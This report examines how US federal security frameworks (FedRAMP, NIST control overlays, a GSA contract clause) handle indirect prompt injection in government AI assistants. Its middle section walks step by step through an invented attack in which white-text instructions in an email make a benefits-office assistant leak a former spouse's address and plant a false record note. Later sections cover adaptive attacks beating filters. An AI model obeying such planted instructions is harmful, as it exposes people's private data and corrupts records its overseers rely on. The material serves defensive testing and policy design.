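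- For input validation, the assessor confirms that the upload page accepts only PDF files and scans them for malware.
- For information flow, the assessor sees that the assistant can email outside addresses, and accepts this because officers have to write to applicants.
- For penetration testing, the testers attack the login page and the servers.

Each control passes, and each judgement is defensible. The planted instruction would still work.

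Penetration testers look for SQL injection without FedRAMP telling them to because they have had more than 20 years to learn how and have standard tools for finding it. A tester who has never attacked a language model may not know where to start, and a provider has little reason to pay for a difficult test that its assessor won't ask about.

Pillitteri and Vassilev accepted part of this criticism. They told their audience that AI guidelines are often very high-level, and that organizations need ones that address AI-specific threats and that assessors can apply consistently. NIST's response is a set of control overlays.

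### NIST's control overlays for AI

An overlay adapts the general catalogue of controls to a particular technology or situation. It can add controls to a baseline, remove them, set their parameters or explain how to apply them. For prompt injection, an overlay could leave CA-8 unchanged but require testers to plant instructions in the documents a model reads.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists five proposed use cases. NIST started the project in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems and renamed it because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

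| Use case | Planned volume | What NIST had released by 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | 8605A | Annotated outline, January 2026 |
| Generative AI, such as an assistant | 8605B | Description in a concept paper |
| Controls for AI developers | 8605C | Description in a concept paper |
| Single agents | 8605D | Description in a concept paper |
| Several agents working together | 8605D | Description in a concept paper |

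The project is behind schedule. NIST originally aimed to publish a first draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. When NIST (2026) released the predictive outline in January, it moved the target for the overview and the predictive volume to the end of June. Neither was on the project's page in October. NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources.

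NIST clearly intends its overlays to cover prompt injection. Pillitteri and Vassilev listed prompt injection and indirect prompt injection among the risks of generative AI, along with the compromise of connected resources. One of their scenarios is very close to the grant office: employees use a language model that another company hosts, and the application retrieves text from the organization's own files, the web or both. But their worked example was model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model itself. They matched it to 11 existing controls, including least privilege and input validation.

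The January outline doesn't mention prompt injection, partly because predictive AI forecasts or classifies things and usually doesn't take instructions. One of its two scenarios is a system that screens job applicants' résumés. Like grant proposals, these come from outsiders with a motive to cheat. For one control on malicious code, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That may work for a classifier, but if the résumés go to a language model, David C's objection applies, because an ordinary sentence can be the command.

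The outline is a better guide to how NIST will treat generative AI. Its 11 example controls all come from the existing catalogue, and NIST leaves their wording unchanged. It adds an explanation to each and fills in a blank in the one on vulnerability scanning, recommending scans when a system is deployed, after significant changes to the model, and at regular intervals. An agency that implemented only NIST's moderate baseline would miss six of the 11, including one on preventing data theft.

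Both sides can find support in NIST's work. NIST has not needed a new control so far, though it has asked whether to add some. But it evidently does not think the baseline alone is enough, or that people will know how to apply it to AI without help.

The outline doesn't assign controls to the model provider or to the organization that deploys the model. NIST's template for each control has no entry for who must carry it out. The template records whether the control is in the moderate baseline, when in the model's life it applies, what the overlay assumes, how to adapt the control and which attacks it addresses.

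The stage of the model's life at which a control applies hints at who is responsible, since an agency that rents a model doesn't train it. NIST may also add notes to a control about models hosted by another company. However, for threat modelling and two other development controls, the outline assumes that the same methods apply whether the work happens inside the system's authorization boundary, elsewhere in the organization or at an outside vendor. The agency and the vendor could therefore each expect the other to do the work.

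The separate volume for AI developers might roughly divide responsibility between providers and agencies. NIST intends it to connect the controls to secure practices for building models, so a provider would use that volume and an agency would use the ones on generative AI and agents. Someone would still have to decide which of them screens retrieved documents, since both can.

NIST lets organizations adopt whichever of its overlays' suggestions they find relevant, so a provider would have to follow them only if FedRAMP or a contract required it. The overlays adapt the controls that Rev5 uses, but new Rev5 applications end in June 2027, the same year NIST hopes to finish the overlays. Newer providers will mostly apply under 20x, which relies on indicators instead. The overlays should help agencies more than providers, since agencies will still use NIST's controls for their own systems.

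### GSA's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) has moved faster with its contracts. It announced the final version of a clause on language models on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its acquisition regulations that contracting officers can use before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

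The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, agent or other product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a law firm alert, says GSA planned to include the clause in a November update of its main contract schedule, from which many agencies order.

The GSA clause's official title concerns safeguarding data, and its terms on model behaviour are mostly about accuracy and bias. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the June draft's treatment of open-source AI and its "unbiased AI principles" when GSA consulted on it. Still, several of the clause's terms could help an agency worried about prompt injection.

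The clause lets the government run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". An agency could choose resistance to prompt injection as one of those factors. The clause overrides a contractor's conflicting terms of service, so a provider presumably couldn't block such a test by citing a general ban on attacking its service. But the right covers assessments of the language model, and it is less clear whether it extends to the provider's connectors and search tools, which create much of the risk in a finished product.

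The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the output less accurate. A new version that followed planted instructions more readily would probably count as having weaker constraints, but the contractor has to notice the difference and judge it material. If the provider never tested the new version for injection, it would have nothing to report. An agency that wanted to retest its assistant after every update also wouldn't hear about most of them.

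**Documentation.** When compliance with the clause depends on how the customer configures and deploys the model, the contractor must supply guidance, documentation and technical capability. That could include instructions for locking down a mailbox connector, which FedRAMP's configuration guide may omit. The requirement doesn't clearly entitle the agency to receive test results.

The government can stop using the model at any time, whereas under the June draft it could suspend use only until the contractor fixed the problem. The right to stop gives an agency some leverage if a provider refuses to discuss a successful attack, although an agency that depends on the product may hesitate to use that right.

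The contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. An injection attack that exposed government data might involve such a violation, but not if the contractor had met its obligations and the agency had given the assistant too much access.

The clause applies to subcontractors that handle government data. A company that sells an assistant built on another firm's model would normally have to pass the obligations on to that firm. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this approach, writing that obligations should apply to whoever handles the data rather than whoever made the model. The company that signed the contract remains responsible for implementing the clause.

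### Other procurement rules

OMB's 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, encourages agencies to write ongoing testing and monitoring into their contracts. An early draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), cited the memorandum for its definition of American AI systems. An agency could use the memorandum to justify asking for injection tests, but would still have to negotiate the term with the provider.

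Congress took a similar approach for the military in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which directed the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to write that framework into contracts. What a mission owner can demand will depend on the wording of its own contract.

| What an agency might want | Under FedRAMP's rules | Under GSA's clause |
|---|---|---|
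| The provider's injection test results | It may request them, but needs a finding of demonstrable need to require them | No clear right |
| Notice of a new model version | Only if the provider treats it as a significant change | Only if the change materially weakens the model |
| Permission to test the model | The rules for agencies don't address this | Yes, by automated assessment |

### Whether an agency may require injection test results

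Suppose the grants agency rents its model from a certified provider and wants to know how often the model obeys instructions hidden in a document. The provider has tested this but hasn't included the results in its certification package.

Someone who thinks the existing controls are enough would tell the agency to start with the package. If the Security Decision Record mentions a red-team exercise, the agency can ask whether it included hostile documents, since that is a request for clarification. It can then ask for the results and notify FedRAMP. If the provider declines, the agency can test its own assistant to find out whether its email tool could send out a rival's details. The provider's results wouldn't show that, so on this view the agency head would struggle to explain why the agency needs them.

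Someone who wants the rules to name injection would say that this advice comes too late, because the agency needs test results before it chooses a model, when it has no assistant to test. Two Class C services can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to injection, and an agency that has already built its assistant on the weaker one will be reluctant to start again. The results would also help the authorizing official decide whether the assistant should have an email tool.

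This is a good argument for a demonstrable need. The agency could point out specifically that the assistant will read text from outsiders who are competing for money, that the package records no injection test, and that the results of such a test would affect which tools the official allows. Showing that the package is "wholly or substantially deficient" would be harder, because it may be sound on encryption, logging and everything else.

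The agency may require the results only after its head or a delegate has made that finding and notified FedRAMP. Even then, the finding doesn't oblige the provider to hand them over. FedRAMP has no reason to revoke a provider's certification for refusing something FedRAMP never required, so the agency can only buy from someone else or use whatever rights it has under its contract.

The procedure is reasonable for an unusual request, but this one shouldn't be unusual, since any agency whose assistant reads outsiders' documents could make the same finding. Providers would then face the duplicate demands that FedRAMP is supposed to prevent. FedRAMP could avoid this by requiring the results itself. Young's memorandum calls for FedRAMP to adapt its baselines to the most salient threats, using analysis produced with CISA, and allows expert red-team assessments during or after the authorization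 process. FedRAMP could leave CA-8 and the other controls unchanged and specify that tests of a model service must include planted instructions. Every model provider's package would then include the results, and no agency would have to show a special need to see them.

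## How control inheritance leaves injection defences untested

An assistant can pass every control in its security plan and still email one person's file to another. An invented example shows how.

A Defense Department office handles benefit claims from military families, and its developers build an assistant for the caseworkers. They rent a language model from a provider whose service is certified at FedRAMP High (now Class D) and has a provisional authorization at IL5. The program they write around the model reads incoming email, searches the office's document store, sends replies and updates case records. No provider holds a 20x certification at Class D yet, so this provider's package describes NIST's controls. The office's authorizing official has signed an ATO for the assistant.

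### The attack step by step

Someone wants to find a former spouse, who has moved away and has a claim with the office.

1. The attacker emails the office with an ordinary question about claims. Below it, in white type, are instructions to find the former spouse's file, put the contents in the reply and note in the record that the claimant requested a copy.
2. The department's email gateway scans the message for malware and spam, finds neither and delivers it.
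3. A caseworker asks the assistant to answer the morning's email. The office's program collects the message from a shared mailbox.
4. The program combines the system prompt, the caseworker's request and the email, and sends them to the model. The provider's service confirms that the program has a valid key and that the request is in the right format.
5. The model follows the hidden instructions and returns a request to search for the former spouse's name.
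6. The program runs the search from its own account, which can open every claimant's file because any caseworker may need any of them. It sends the file to the model.
7. The model writes a polite reply containing the new address and asks to use the email tool. The program sends the reply, since caseworkers write to outside addresses all day.
8. The model asks to add the false note to the case record, and the program adds it.

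Every account had permission for what it did, and nobody broke into anything. The provider's service only received and returned text. The office's program ran the search, sent the email and wrote the false note.

Several defences could have stopped the attack. The provider's model might have ignored the hidden instructions, or a filter might have caught them. The office's program might have refused to open a file unrelated to the email or to send its contents to a stranger. Before signing the ATO, the official needed to know whether anyone had tested these defences.

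### Dividing ten controls

The table divides ten controls between the provider and the office. It follows the wording of the controls and the general split that AWS publishes for Bedrock. A real provider might divide some rows differently.

| Control | Provider's part | Agency's part | What the provider's package shows | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access enforcement (AC-3) | Admit only authorized accounts to the service and keep customers' data apart | Decide which case files the assistant may open, and enforce it | Outsiders and other customers can't get in | Whether an email about one claim can lead the assistant to open another |
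| Information flow enforcement (AC-4) | Control flows within the service | Control what may go from case files to outside addresses | The service's own flows follow its rules | Whether a file can leave in a reply |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Limit the access of its staff and software | Give the assistant only the tools and records each task needs | The provider's accounts have limited access | Whether the assistant's account has too much |
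| System monitoring (SI-4) | Watch the service for intrusions | Watch the assistant's searches, emails and record changes | Monitoring works on the provider's systems | Whether anyone would notice the reply |
| Input validation (SI-10) | Check requests to the service | Check emails and documents before the model reads them | The service rejects malformed requests | Instructions written in ordinary prose |
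| Audit record generation (AU-12) | Log calls to the model | Log which email, file and tool each action involved | The service produces logs | Whether the office can trace the leak to the email |
| Information exchange (CA-3) | Make agreements for its own connections | Make agreements for the assistant's links to other systems | The provider manages its connections | The links to the mailbox and case records |
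| Penetration testing (CA-8) | Test the components it selects | Attack the whole assistant, including with planted emails | Testers attacked those components | The office's tools, and perhaps injection altogether |
| Vulnerability scanning (RA-5) | Scan its servers and software | Scan its own program | The provider looks for known flaws | The model's tendency to follow planted instructions |
| Incident handling (IR-4) | Handle incidents in the service | Shut off tools, correct records and find other leaks | The provider has a working procedure | Whether the office can recognize and stop the attack |

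All ten are hybrid controls here. Most of them, or extensions of them, are on FedRAMP's yearly list for Class D. But AC-4, CA-3 and the main SI-4 control are not, so the provider's evidence for them could be up to three years old.

Even monthly assessments of the provider would leave most entries in the last column untested, because those entries concern things the office built.

Microsoft publishes something close to a control-by-control responsibility matrix. Its *Details of the NIST SP 800-53 Rev. 5 Regulatory Compliance built-in initiative* matches NIST's controls to automated checks in Azure and includes an ownership entry. A similar list for IL5 sorts controls by whether the customer, Microsoft or both are responsible. Both lists cover Azure in general rather than a model service, and Microsoft cautions that the checks give "only a partial view" of compliance. The checks could help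 the office find a badly configured storage account, but not an assistant that follows instructions in strangers' emails.

### Components outside the provider's scope

The office's program, mailbox connection, document search and record-updating tool are outside the certified offering. The provider was right to leave them out, since it has never seen them. They go untested only if the office's assessment also omits them, which could easily happen if the security plan describes the assistant as "an application that uses a FedRAMP High model service" and the assessor concentrates on the service.

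Some of the provider's software may also be outside the scope. AWS tells Bedrock customers to keep updating their SDK, a kit of code that developers build into their own programs. It probably falls under FedRAMP's exclusion for separately installed software, so the office would have to check it along with the rest of its program.

In October 2026, FedRAMP linked AC-4 to the provider's duty to document information flows. The provider's diagram would show a prompt arriving from a customer and a response going back. The office's diagram would show its program exchanging data with a mailbox and a document store. Both diagrams could be accurate, and assessors could approve both, even though neither showed the attack's route from a stranger's email through the model to somebody else's file and out again by email.

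The office could notice this route while meeting CA-3. The control's wording, which FedRAMP reproduces, requires an agreement for each exchange with another system, covering the interface, the security requirements and each side's responsibilities. If another team runs the mail system, the two teams could discuss hostile messages while they write the agreement. If the mailbox belongs to the same system as the assistant, a related control, CA-9, requires the office to authorize and document the internal connection. Either document could still cover passwords and encryption thoroughly without addressing the text of the emails.

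### Hybrid controls recorded as fully inherited

Suppose the employee writing the office's security plan reaches AC-6. The provider's package lists the control as fully implemented, and an assessor confirmed this within the past year. The employee marks AC-6 as inherited and moves on to the next control.

The provider's entry is true, but it covers the provider's own engineers and servers. The office's program still has an account that can open every claimant's file. NIST makes the system's owner responsible for implementing, assessing and monitoring the system-specific part of a hybrid control. Once the plan lists the control as "inherited", the office no longer counts that part as its own work, and an assessor who follows the plan has no reason to look for it.

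NIST warns organizations not to assume that an inherited control deals with their own risk just because it has the same identifier, and says they should examine the values in the control's blanks. This advice has mattered more since June, when FedRAMP removed most of the values it used to set. One provider might now define penetration testing as a test of every component that handles prompts, twice a year, and another as a yearly test of its internet-facing servers. Both would appear as "CA-8, inherited" in a hurried plan.

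FedRAMP is also retiring the customer responsibility matrix, which would have had a row reminding the employee that AC-6 was partly the office's job.

The logging control, AU-12, is also easy to misread. The provider's logs would show that the office's program called the model several times in a minute. Investigators would also need a record connecting the email to the search, the file and the reply, and only the office's program has all of that information. If the plan listed AU-12 as inherited, the developers may never have written the code to save it.

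Better evidence of who did what might not help. The non-repudiation control in Class D (AU-10) requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for that person, took certain actions. FedRAMP specifies that these actions include modifying and sending data. If the office applied AU-10 to its own system, it could prove that the assistant sent the file while working for the caseworker, which would be accurate but unfair to the caseworker.

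### Controls tested at the wrong layer

A control can also pass a competent test that is unrelated to prompt injection, and input validation is the clearest example. SI-10, as given in Cloudaware's *SI-10 Information Input Validation*, requires an organization to check the validity of whichever inputs it lists. The accompanying discussion, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-10*, mainly covers form fields and structured messages such as commands and queries. It recommends screening inputs before they reach an interpreter (software that carries out commands).

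A language model is an interpreter in roughly this sense, so the office could list the body of each email as an input under SI-10. But the provider's assessor is likely to test the provider's interface by sending requests with missing fields, oversized values or forbidden characters, which the service rejects. In the attack, every request was well formed, because the email was valid text in a field meant for text. The provider passes SI-10, but the result doesn't show how the model handles instructions in an email.

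The office could make a similar mistake in its own tests. Its testers might type hostile instructions into the assistant's chat window and see the model refuse. This would be some evidence of how the assistant handles a dishonest caseworker, but the caseworker in the example was honest and the hostile instructions came from another source.

AWS offers an optional check for Bedrock agents that could have the same limitation. Before the agent starts work, a model classifies the user's input as safe or unsafe to process. If the agent collects the emails after this check, the check covers only the user's request, "Please answer this morning's email". AWS lets customers rewrite the check's prompt, but the office would still have to route the emails through the check.

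Access controls can also mislead testers. AC-3 concerns who may access information, whereas AC-4, as NIST explains, concerns where the information may travel. A tester who confirms that the assistant can open only the files that caseworkers may open has tested AC-3 correctly. That test would not have caught the harm in this case, because caseworkers were allowed to open the former spouse's file and the harm came from where it went afterward.

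A tester can also check AC-4 at too low a level. NIST's examples include filters that examine network packet headers and others that examine message content. A firewall that allows the mail server to reach the internet is working as intended when it lets the reply out. A content filter could compare the reply with the case file and block it because the address in the file belongs to someone other than the recipient.

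### Changes after the assessment

Even a good test shows only how the assistant behaved when it was tested. The provider can later change the model or its filters, and the office can change the assistant's tools.

In February, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) set a goal for most Rev5 providers to notify agencies of significant changes, instead of requesting approval, by the end of the year. FedRAMP argued that the old process had encouraged companies to build separate government versions of their products and delayed agencies' access to new features. Notification becomes mandatory for Rev5 providers on 1 January 2027, with a grace period until 1 June.

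FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires providers to categorize significant changes, which are those likely to have a substantive effect on a system's security or privacy. A change of certification class needs a new assessment, while the other three categories need at most a notice.

| Category | What it covers | Notice to agencies | FedRAMP's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular upkeep | None | Patches, performance tuning, normal fixes and improvements |
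| Adaptive | Changes that aren't routine but don't bring substantive new risks that need in-depth assessment | Within 10 business days after the provider finishes | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services |
| Transformative | Changes that bring such risks | 30 business days before the provider starts, again 10 business days before, and twice afterwards | Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way, for example through a new third-party service |

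The provider first asks whether a change is routine, then whether it is transformative, and treats everything else as adaptive. An early draft, FedRAMP's *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, made the provider "solely responsible" for this decision and predicted that the vast majority of notified changes would be adaptive. The final rules still leave the decision to the provider, which must keep records of how it decided but has to show them only to FedRAMP, and only on request.

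Most changes to a model service fit one of these cases:

- **The provider adds a new model alongside the old one.** FedRAMP's own example makes this adaptive. The office may not hear about it until two weeks afterwards, but this does little harm if the assistant keeps calling the old model until the developers switch.
- **The provider replaces the model behind an existing name.** FedRAMP gives no example of this. A major new version seems at least adaptive, because it isn't regular upkeep and someone needs to verify it. But a provider that adjusts its model every few weeks could reasonably call each adjustment a normal improvement, and then it wouldn't send a notice at all.
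- **The provider adds a tool or connector.** A connector that sends federal data to another company's service is probably transformative, so agencies would get about six weeks' warning. A tool that only searches files the customer has already uploaded could be adaptive.
- **The office adds a tool of its own.** The notification rules don't apply, because the tool isn't part of the provider's service.

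The most troublesome case for prompt injection is when a provider replaces the model behind an existing name. The office's code stays the same, but the new version may follow planted instructions more or less readily, and the provider may not know which. FedRAMP treats a change as transformative if it alters the service's risk profile, so a provider ought to classify the replacement as transformative if testing shows that the new version is much easier to mislead, but it would have no reason to do so if it hadn't tested the model.

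When a notice does arrive, it must summarize the effect on customers, including any change in what they must configure, and include a copy of the provider's business or security impact analysis. An adaptive notice must also mention any new risks the provider identified. The office can check the notice for injection results, although nothing requires the provider to measure them.

FedRAMP recommends, but does not require, that an independent assessor review the plan for a transformative change beforehand if some of the security decisions need human judgement. During an emergency, a provider may make even a transformative change first and send the notices later. That could help agencies if the provider is rushing out a better filter after an attack.

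DISA's requirement of 30 days' notice also applies, because the service has an IL5 authorization. The office might therefore hear about a new model in advance through the Defense Department and only afterwards through FedRAMP. If the provider considers the update routine under both sets of rules, the office might not hear about it at all.

In describing the 20x pilot process, FedRAMP said that authorizing officials are expected to "account for the risk of cloud service providers making changes". They can hardly do this by reading notices alone, because routine changes don't produce any.

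The office's own changes can matter more than the provider's. Suppose the first version of the assistant could only draft replies. The office tested it with planted emails and found that some distorted the drafts, but the official accepted the risk because a caseworker read every draft before sending it. In the spring, the developers let the assistant send simple replies by itself. In the summer, the provider replaced the model with a newer one under the same name. The test report in the ATO file now describes a combination of model and tools that no longer exists, and caseworkers no longer read every reply before it is sent, which was the official's reason for accepting the risk.

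NIST's controls on change should prevent this. CM-4, as FedRAMP reproduces it, requires an analysis of a change's security impact before the change takes effect. Enhancements to CM-3 and CM-4 require testing beforehand and a check afterwards that the affected controls still work. But the developers have to recognize which controls the change affects. Letting the assistant send email affects AC-4 most of all, and a developer who sees the change as a small convenience may not realize this.

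### A finished assistant with the provider's connectors

Suppose instead that the office buys a finished assistant, and the certified offering includes the connectors the provider built to the mailbox and the document store. The ten controls then divide differently.

| Controls | How the division changes |
|---|---|
| SI-10, AU-12, CA-8, RA-5 | Most of the work moves to the provider, which can screen emails as the connector retrieves them, log each use of a tool and test the product with planted instructions |
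| AC-4, SI-4, CA-3, IR-4 | The provider takes on a larger share, but the office still decides where its data may go, approves the connection, watches its own mail and records, and responds to leaks |
| AC-3, AC-6 | Most of the work stays with the office, which decides what each caseworker can open and who gets each connector |

The provider built nearly the whole route the attack takes, so its package could now contain evidence about nearly the whole attack, depending on which tests the provider chose. An assessor could still examine the connector's encryption and sign-in without sending a hostile email through it.

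Employees can also more easily mark a hybrid control as fully inherited, because the provider handles so much of it. An employee who correctly records that the provider screens incoming email may not notice that the office has given every caseworker's AI assistant access to every file.

Changes are harder for the office to follow when it uses a finished assistant, because the provider controls the system prompt, the connectors and the model, and can change all of them. A customer that wrote its own program would at least know that its tools had stayed the same.

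The provider probably doesn't sell a connector for the office's case-record system. If the developers write one, the office has to secure and test it just as it would in the custom version. The provider's screening of the mailbox might still help, but the provider can't know that its assistant can now alter benefit records.

### What the office's plan and test should contain

The office can address all of these problems in documents it already has to produce. PL-2, the control on security plans, requires a plan to describe the system's connections to other systems and the specific threats that concern the organization, so the office can name indirect prompt injection as a threat and describe the casework attack. Under CA-2, the authorizing official or a representative must approve the assessment plan before the assessment begins, so the official can refuse to approve a plan that doesn't include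 planted emails.

| Problem | What to put in the security plan | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Components outside the provider's scope | A diagram that follows outside text from the mailbox through the model to every tool, with an owner for each part | The complete assistant, with its real connections and planted emails |
| Hybrid controls recorded as inherited | Separate entries for the provider's part and the office's part, each with its own evidence | The office's part of each control |
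| Tests at the wrong layer | The attack that each control should stop, and the point at which it should act | Whether a file leaves or a record changes |
| Changes after the assessment | The model version, tools and permissions in use at the time of the test, and the events that require a new test | The same attacks again after each such event, and at fixed intervals |

For AC-4, the plan might specify that the program sends details from a case file only to the address recorded in that file. For AC-3, it might specify that while the assistant is answering an email about one claim, the program lets it open only that claim. Both are definite rules in ordinary software that an assessor can check without judging whether the model is trustworthy. In the example, the AC-3 rule would have blocked the search, and the AC-4 rule would have blocked the reply.

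The plan should also state what the office can't do. Cloudaware's *SI-10(5) Information Input Validation* describes an extension of SI-10 that restricts inputs to trusted sources or approved formats. An office that serves the public can't limit its email to trusted senders. It could direct simple enquiries to a web form with a few fixed fields, but people would still email about complicated problems, and the assistant would have to read prose from strangers or leave those emails to the caseworkers.

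Testers need a copy of the assistant with invented claimants, so a successful attack doesn't disclose anyone's real address. They should send each planted email many times and in several wordings, because a model may ignore an instruction once and follow it the next time. They should then check the outgoing mail and the case records. An assistant can write a sensible reply to the caseworker after it has sent the file, so a tester who read only the reply would record a pass.

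The test should also cover the response. Staff on duty should have to notice the leak, switch off the email tool, use the logs to find which message caused the leak, and search for other files sent the same way. If they need the provider's help, they should find out during the exercise whom to call. The false note in the record is a good test of their thoroughness, because a hurried investigator would conclude from it that the claimant had asked for the file.

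The office needs a named person who reads the provider's notices and can order a new test. That person should order one when the provider announces a new model or AI feature, or when the office adds a tool or permission. Tests on the fixed schedule are for routine updates that nobody announces. If the provider lets customers choose a model version, the office can keep using the tested version until it has tested the next one. If not, the official should know when signing the ATO that the model may change without notice, and could therefore decide to keep requiring a caseworker's approval for every outgoing email.

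## Whether agencies can contain injection in models they do not control

An agency that rents a model can screen what the model reads, add warnings to the system prompt and restrict the assistant's tools, but it can't retrain the model. Experiments since 2025 suggest that filters and warnings stop casual attackers but often fail against determined ones. Fixed limits on tools don't depend on recognizing an attack, but they also prevent some useful work.

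### Filters and prompts that a customer can add

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' attempts to get harmful answers) in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Most of the defences had let almost no attacks through in their developers' own tests, but those tests generally used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones.

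Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt to each defence. Their software wrote a hostile text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

| Defence against injection | How it works | Can a customer add it to a hosted model? | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
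|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off parts of the prompt so the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text | Yes | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Yes | Over 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate filter classifies the text | Yes | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate filter classifies the text | Yes | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | Yes, at extra cost | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
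| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | No | 96% |

The rates don't rank the defences, because the researchers tested different defences on different tasks. But fixed attacks succeeded far less often on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks, with rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching.

Prompt sandwiching failed partly because an attacker can present the planted task as a step that the user's request requires. Repeating the request then doesn't discredit the planted text. The filters had a similar problem because many of the successful texts read like ordinary office policy. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block much honest correspondence. In the benefits office, a claimant who writes "please send a copy of my file to my new address" is asking for roughly what an attacker would.

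Nasr and colleagues tested Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google, but not Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails or Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which agencies on those companies' clouds are more likely to use. Those filters also classify text, so they may well have the same weakness, but their success rates could be better or worse than Model Armor's. An agency that plans to rely on one should have testers adapt their attacks to it.

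The experiment did favour the attackers. They had ample computing power, and the software that attacked the filters received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which someone emailing a benefits office would not. But anyone can buy a commercial filter and test attacks against it before writing to the agency. The contestants had only limited information and feedback, yet on a selected group of tasks they collectively broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded on 69% of the tasks.

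Filters are still worth having, in part because they are cheap. *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses* (2026), a case study of a chatbot platform, shows how an organization with little money can combine warnings in the prompt with a ready-made detector that works with any model and can check both users' questions and retrieved documents. The platform's developers added the detector because warnings alone were poor at catching subtle instructions inside retrieved text. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, but found that stacking several did not solve the problem.

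### How well the models resist

Only the provider can make the model itself harder to mislead. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one method, in which OpenAI trained a model to attack its other models and used what it found to make them more robust. MetaSecAlign also trained a model on attacks and did badly, but Nasr and colleagues attribute such failures to training on fixed or weak attacks. In earlier work on image recognition, training helped when the attacks kept adapting to the model. Training against an automated attacker that improves through self-play is closer to that approach.

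OpenAI has made large gains this way. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the success rate of indirect injections fell from 3.77% to 0.21% per attempt, about eighteenfold. However, the attacks came from the GPT-Red evaluations, and OpenAI used the same approach in training. On an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, only about threefold. The two tests count success differently, but some of the improvement may be specific to the kind of attack OpenAI trains against.

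Models from the same company can also differ a lot. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a failure rate of 2.87% for Sol, another GPT-6 model. If OpenAI measured both models the same way, planted instructions succeed nearly 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra. An agency would want to know this before switching models.

Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to a common standard. It uses attacks people wrote for public competitions and covers coding, tool use, and operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results for several companies' models.

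| Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The comparison is only approximate. Anthropic reports on 1,804 attacks and OpenAI on 1,810, so the two sets were not identical. Anthropic kept its general safety filters on but turned off its injection-specific ones, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Anthropic also leaves out models that competitors have already attacked directly. Those models tend to do worse because some of the attacks were written for them.

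The benchmark also changes. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, less than half the 4.8% in the September card. Anthropic had meanwhile added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean Opus 5 had become weaker. An agency that compared the old score with a rival's new one would be misled.

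PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark whose attacks have succeeded against Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells AI security, so it has an interest in showing that its attacks are stronger than others. If the claim is right, a perfect score for Gemini 4 Carbon on another test would not mean that the model is immune to injection.

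### What happens when the attacker adapts

Gray Swan's benchmark is a fixed set of attacks, so it has the weakness that Nasr and colleagues identified. Anthropic criticizes fixed tests for the same reason, so it also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it against the new one.

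The table gives Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1. The coding test uses a stronger version of Shade that Gray Swan recently developed. The browser test uses attacks that testers developed against an older Claude model.

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With Anthropic's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, in 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, in 36 of 40 scenarios |
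| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 of 110 scenarios | None |

In coding, the safeguards stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but a persistent attacker still got through in nearly as many scenarios as without them. Anthropic considers this a stress test, not a realistic attack, because a real attacker doesn't know the exact set-up and risks detection with each attempt.

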